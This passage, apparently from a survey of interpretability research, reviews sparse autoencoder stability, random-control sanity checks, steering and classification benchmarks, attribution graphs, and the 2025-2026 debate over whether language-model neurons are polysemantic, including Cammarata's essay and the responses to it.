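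Even dictionaries of the same size differ from one training run to the next. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, so that only the random starting weights differed. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. They counted a latent as reappearing in another dictionary if its cosine similarity with a direction there was at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With much longer training, the unstable share fell to about 8% and levelled off.

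The unstable latents had less effect on the model's predictions, and removing many of them barely changed these. Many responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. They tended to lie in a lower-dimensional part of the activation space that was much the same in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features shared a single plane. The autoencoders found the plane each time but divided it up differently. If this happens in real models, the way an autoencoder divides such a region into individual latents is partly arbitrary, although the region itself is not.

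Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. Autoencoders trained with the original penalty, instead of a fixed number of active latents, had fewer than 1% unstable latents but produced less accurate reconstructions. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) also reports more consistent dictionaries with the original penalty on GPT-2 Small.

Peng and colleagues argue that this variation is compatible with one true list. They assume that every vector is a sum of at most K of M fixed directions, called atoms, and that the atoms occur in all combinations and do not overlap too much. They prove that no other dictionary of the same kind can then rebuild all the vectors exactly with fewer active directions per vector. A dictionary with fewer directions in total must sometimes use at least twice as many for a single vector. They also prove that a dictionary too small to hold every atom will still learn the most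 common ones, as long as the atoms left out are rare enough in total. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones.

In dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions for one embedding model and 69% for the other had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. Comparing the latents' activity instead of their directions gave shares of 60% and 66%. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, the share was at most 15%.

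These results show that dictionaries of different sizes have much in common, but a latent that persists across sizes is not necessarily an atom. Peng and colleagues used a cosine of 0.7 as their main threshold for a match, and an equal mixture of two features at right angles has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so a mixture could count as a match for either feature. They also have not tested the theory on the residual streams on which researchers usually train autoencoders.

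Peng and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Leask and colleagues, who found more combinations in larger dictionaries. The difference may arise because a tight limit on active latents favors combinations. Leask and colleagues' dictionaries had only about 35 to 44 active latents per token at every size, whereas Peng and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. Peng and colleagues also found that latents for related word beginnings, such as "ad" and "ap", overlapped less in their largest dictionary than in one a quarter of its size, as one would expect if combinations were breaking up.

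### Scores and random controls

In the 2022 experiments, autoencoders that reconstructed artificial data well had usually found the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, with data built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. The autoencoders had the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder, which fixes only the average number of active latents across a batch of inputs, explained about 67% of the variance. But only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of its latents.

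A TopK autoencoder, which keeps the same number of latents active on every input, recovered 99.9% of the directions from the same data. The data therefore contained the necessary information, and the failure came from the training method. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the TopK autoencoder recovered 43% and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so this measure did not reflect the difference in recovery.

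Korznikov and colleagues then trained restricted autoencoders on real language models. In one version, the directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, each direction could change, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction had to stay at or above 0.8. They compared these baselines with ordinary autoencoders on four common tests.

| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
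| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automated explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted autoencoders did well on all four tests, but training could still change their directions substantially. A direction at the cosine limit of 0.8 is 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction that training can choose. In the smaller model's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, far below 0.6. When the directions were completely fixed, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. Detecting concepts was a weaker test, because at one sparsity level the fixed random directions did as well as the trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues presented their findings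 as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

Another control randomises the language model instead of the autoencoder. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*). The scores of trained and random models for automated explanations were closest at the larger sizes. When the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector for each token every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance. Random models probably score so well because a random network passes on some of the structure of its input. A latent that detects one particular word is easy to explain even if the network has learned nothing.

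Latents from trained and random models still differed in ways that the usual scores missed. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, whereas in random models they stayed tied to one or a few. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that few latents reappeared across training runs on a random GPT-2, while a large share did on the trained one. Reappearance is therefore a useful check on automated explanations, although it cannot show that the model uses a latent.

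### Steering and detecting concepts

If latents match the model's own features, they should be good tools for changing its behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their answers. The concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, 500 for each of four layers. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any of them is zero. Prompting, which tells the model to include the concept, averaged 0.894, while steering with latents averaged 0.165. Latents were also not competitive at detecting concepts. Simple methods did best, such as subtracting the average activations of texts without the concept from those of texts with it.

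The comparison depends on the quality of the labels. A latent labelled from the texts that activate it may affect the model's output differently from what the label suggests, or hardly at all. The competing methods could also learn from labelled examples of each concept, which the autoencoders had not used. In *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) therefore used labelled data to choose latents. They looked for latents whose activity matched the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and dropped those that seemed to have little effect on the output. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent.

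With this selection, latents came close to LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, but remained behind prompting. This shows that poor choice of latents accounts for a good part of the weak result in *AxBench*. The improvement may not hold for every concept a user might name, since Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags. Their method also requires labels, while one of the main attractions of sparse autoencoders is that they need none.

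Better selection of latents without that filter has brought smaller gains. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an automated system that examines both what activates a latent and how the latent affects the output. The system raised the average score on *AxBench* concepts by 23% from a baseline of 0.140, still far below the score for prompting. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents with the highest statistical scores are often not the best for steering, and suggests adding related latents that have split from the same feature.

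Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues obtained a similarly negative result for classification in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They trained classifiers on latents and on raw activations for more than a hundred tasks, including under difficult conditions such as scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. The classifiers trained on latents sometimes did better on individual tasks, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods and choosing the best method for each task brought no consistent improvement.

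All these comparisons start from a concept that someone has already named, which gives supervised methods an advantage. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Discovery is also closer to the original hope of finding dangers that nobody had thought of. The steering and classification results provide little evidence of how well autoencoders do this, but absorption and missing features limit it too.

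### Unexplained error, curved features and attribution graphs

Every dictionary leaves part of the activations unexplained. In Leask and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, going from 768 to 98,304 latents reduced the average squared error from 2.72 to 1.14. The first doubling of the dictionary's size cut the error by 18%, and the last cut it by 6%. The remaining error also worsens the model's predictions. When OpenAI inserted the reconstructions from its 16-million-latent dictionary into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

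Some of this error may consist of rare features that a larger dictionary would find. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that a linear function of the original activations could predict about half of the error, and that larger autoencoders mostly made large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. So the error is not just random noise, and may contain structure that a sum of a few directions cannot capture.

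Engels, Michaud and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months likewise. By changing a model's position on the circle, they could change its answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. A dictionary can represent the circle with seven latents, one for each day, or with four that point right, left, up and down, because combining at most two of them can give any point in the plane. Turning all four by the same angle gives another dictionary that works equally well. No single latent in any of these dictionaries shows that the days form a circle.

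Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary features can produce curves if they tend to be active together in the right pattern, and they found small groups of latents that traced out dates and colours in this way. Curves therefore don't rule out a list of individual features. But a list of separate latents would still omit how they fit together, and the model needs that structure to calculate with days.

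Anthropic has tried to describe such relations with attribution graphs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. They used these to trace how latents in one layer affect those in later layers. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with that for California, the model answered Sacramento.

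This evidence ranks near the top of Shi and colleagues' scale because the researchers predicted the effect of a change and then observed it. However, the graphs include uninterpreted error terms and do not explain why the model attends to some earlier tokens and not others. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from the graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases the graphs covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

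## The dispute over whether neurons need untangling (2025 and 2026)

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders approximate a model's activations, leaving some error unexplained. A circuit made of the model's own neurons has no such error, but many interpretability researchers had come to think neurons were too polysemantic to read directly. Several groups began to question that view in late 2025. In October 2026, one of the researchers who had proposed superposition in 2020 argued that they had misread their own evidence.

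### Working with the network's own parts

In November 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that it had found small circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with about 460,000 neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, gave the model pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent". They measured m, how strongly the model preferred the right verb form ("are" or "is") to the wrong one. They then ranked neurons by their estimated effect on m, kept the top ones as the circuit and fixed all the others at their average activations. A circuit's faithfulness is

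(m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the whole model − m with nothing)

where "nothing" means fixing every neuron at its average. If m is 3.8 with the circuit, 0 with nothing and 4 with the whole model, the faithfulness is 0.95. About 200 neurons were enough for a score close to 1, counting a neuron separately for each token on which it mattered. Fixing just those neurons at their averages removed almost all of the model's preference for the right verb.

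Neurons had done much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers had used the MLP's output instead of the neurons' activations. The MLP adds this output vector to the residual stream, and each of its coordinates mixes contributions from all the neurons. Circuits built from the activations, before this mixing, were about 100 times smaller. The remaining gap came from how researchers estimated each neuron's effect. The usual method averages the slope of m at several points between the two inputs, which is noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead treated the model's non-linear steps as linear around a single input and multiplied the change in a neuron's activation by one slope. With both changes, circuits of neurons were as small as circuits of latents.

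They also repeated Anthropic's experiment in which a model names the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small sets of neurons that map the city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the model's answer. But a small circuit can still be hard to read. Two hundred polysemantic neurons could control the choice of a verb, and the agreement test doesn't show what those neurons do on other texts.

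In the same month, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers in which most of the weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. On simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the matching quotation mark, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted text equally well. This is a version of the 2022 strategy of building models without superposition, and it has a similar drawback. Sparser weights made the models less capable, and the researchers had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

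Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products, splits up the weights of a trained model instead. Its method, VPD, looks for simple parts that add up to the original weights, with the model needing only a few of them for any one input. The parts don't have to line up with neurons, so their number gives some indication of how many separate things a layer computes. If an MLP computed many more functions than it has neurons, we would expect VPD to find more parts than neurons. Linsefors (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that VPD found fewer. This is only indirect evidence, because the number of parts may depend on the method's settings, as the number of latents does for an autoencoder.

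### Making polysemantic neurons by compression

An experiment from October 2026 supports the older view. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each of its MLPs had 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active could contribute at each token. These neurons were fairly easy to interpret. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell whether the neuron was active on a text 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary transformer with the same loss. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

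The researchers then trained a layer of 1,024 ordinary, dense neurons to reproduce the outputs of one of the sparse layers, which it did fairly accurately. To see how the smaller layer did this, they measured which neurons in the two layers tended to be active together. A typical sparse neuron was associated mainly with about 20 dense ones, and a typical dense neuron mainly with about 150 sparse ones. These figures are roughly consistent, since 8,192 × 20 / 1,024 = 160. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons that dealt with body parts after "own", verbs after "they", time expressions after "upon" and words after "together".

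This shows that polysemantic neurons appear when a small layer has to perform the same computation as a much larger sparse one. However, the researchers created the shortage themselves by training 1,024 neurons to copy 8,192. A small network trained directly on text might learn fewer and coarser functions instead of packing many unrelated ones together. The ordinary transformer's score of 61% suggests its neurons were hard to interpret too, but that score is based on short descriptions by a small language model, and better tools might have produced a higher one.

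Because Korznikov and colleagues knew the sparse neurons' output directions, they could also check how well other methods recovered them. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's direction and the closest learned direction was 0.71 for a transcoder and only 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder, although both had the right number of latents.

### Cammarata's essay

Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, was an author of *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that described superposition in InceptionV1. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for that network's polysemantic neurons. The disagreement is about what happens when a network runs short of neurons. In the superposition account, training puts unrelated features on the same neuron because they rarely interfere, so one of a neuron's meanings gives no clue to the others. Cammarata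 argued that training mostly groups related things more coarsely, so that a small network has one neuron for all cars while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

The essay returns to the car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. If the dog neurons were storing it for later layers, as the 2020 paper assumed, some later neuron should combine them in a way that picks out cars. Cammarata now says no neuron does this, and that the connections are a case of ordinary generalization. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind. He also now thinks the neuron for cat faces and car fronts responds to a V shape they share, although the 2020 paper had found no common property.

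Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, but in the new one, 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Since the new network was no larger, this is strong evidence that a shortage of neurons did not cause the mixtures in the original. But InceptionV1 sorts images into about 1,000 classes and has about as many neurons in its last layer, so it may never have needed much superposition there. The other networks he trained help to answer this objection, because he found them broadly readable across a 300-fold range of sizes. Even so, a language model has to represent far more than an image classifier does.

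Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new meanings from old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. The explanation is plausible for neurons that researchers have followed through training, but it is easy to overuse because a chain of associations can link almost any two things. A good control would measure how often people find equally convincing links between examples from different neurons.

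For modern language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The audits count poles, meaning the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. Neurons in such models compute two weighted sums of their inputs, g and u, and combine them:

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so g works roughly like a gate. When g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is about 5.7. When g = 3 and u = −2, it is about −5.7, and the neuron adds the same direction to the residual stream with the opposite sign. When g = −3 and u = 2, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about −0.3. Quite different inputs can therefore produce the neuron's positive and negative activations.

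Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He stresses that these figures depend on how weak an activation one counts and what one regards as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to steam engines and stories of other voyages.

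Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes neurons look cleaner than counting whole neurons would. A neuron that responds to one topic with positive values and an unrelated one with negative values has two clean poles, but the toy models of 2022 learned this same arrangement when they stored two features in one dimension, and there it counted as superposition. Even so, the estimate is far above those from 2023. The median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer transformer scored 0 for interpretability, and an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and standards have all changed since then, and it is unclear how much each contributed to the difference.

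### Measurements on modern language models

Goodfire published more systematic evidence on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router selects a few groups of neurons, called experts, to run for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

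The researchers then traced what drives each neuron and how later parts of the model use its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested. Given only the description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its activations with ones that a language model had guessed from the description. On texts where the neuron was highly active, this undid 73% of the damage from removing it that the researchers considered restorable. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

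The test against random text is fairly easy, because random text rarely resembles whatever activates a neuron. A description that is too broad or lists several unrelated topics could still score well. The 73% figure is more informative, since it comes from a test that requires predicting the activation token by token and measures the effect on the model. But Tigges and colleagues all work for a company that would benefit commercially if neurons were easy to interpret, and they tested only one model.

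They also judge a neuron mainly by what it does in the model, and only secondarily by how similar the texts that activate it are. For example, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a Llama neuron that is active both on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it helps the model produce the name John.

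In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. These results weaken the case that neurons need untangling, but not every neuron is a good detector. For example, someone who watched the John neuron for signs of password cracking would get false alarms from questions about the Bible.

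### Objections

Cammarata's essay drew enthusiastic reactions online, but several prominent researchers were sceptical. MIT Technology Review interviewed some of them, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a press digest from Newsroom America. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought that the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think that it significantly changed the overall picture. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), he objected that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata has said that some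 people took his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's figure doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90%, because one can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together to produce an answer. Potts's description of the essay as a hunch fits the essay's preliminary audits better than it fits the paper by Tigges and colleagues, which came out three weeks later.

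*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the ablation test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed many more in total. The number needed also rose with model size in the other three families of dense models (those without separate experts).

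| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers indicate how long a full explanation might be, but they do not establish that the neurons are polysemantic, because a larger model could use more clean neurons. Transluce's circuits were much smaller because they only had to account for the choice between two verb forms, whereas here the model had to preserve nearly all of its next-token predictions.

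inneratom-ai also questioned how sparse Goodfire's model really is. Tigges and colleagues had left out the shared expert, which runs on every token. With its neurons included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look selective partly because the router sends them similar tokens. In two such models, sorting the tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. They also plan a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% directly.

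### Superposition in the residual stream

In a post of 27 November, Linsefors suggests that both sides may be partly right. Linsefors expects a well-trained transformer close to its full capacity to have something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons.

Compression is more necessary in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and the neurons of all 32 layers write to it, so there are about 112 neurons per dimension. Their output directions must therefore overlap even if every neuron has a single clear meaning. When k neurons are active with strength 1 and have random output directions in d dimensions, the interference in reading another direction is typically about √(k/d). With 400 active neurons and 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.3, compared with a signal of 1. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well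 would create too much noise, and that the extra computation needed to correct the errors would probably not be worthwhile.

If this is true, Cammarata can be right about neurons while other researchers still have good reason to train dictionaries on the residual stream, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 Sonnet. It would also explain why the connections between neurons are not readable even when the neurons are. To find how strongly one neuron directly affects another in a later layer, researchers multiply the direction the first writes to the residual stream by the direction the second reads from it. Because so many directions overlap, some of these products will be large by chance, even for neurons that are never active together. Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic made this point in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), two months before Cammarata's essay,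 and argued that such misleading connections would remain even with a perfect list of features.

Turner and colleagues also describe neurons as polysemantic, however, and Linsefors's view does not reconcile the two sides on this point. The toy networks of 2022 learned to compute with more features than their neurons could handle separately, at least when the features were very rare. Linsefors argues that the noise would outweigh this advantage in a full transformer. That depends on how rare the features are and how many are active together, and researchers have not measured either for a complete set of features in a large model.
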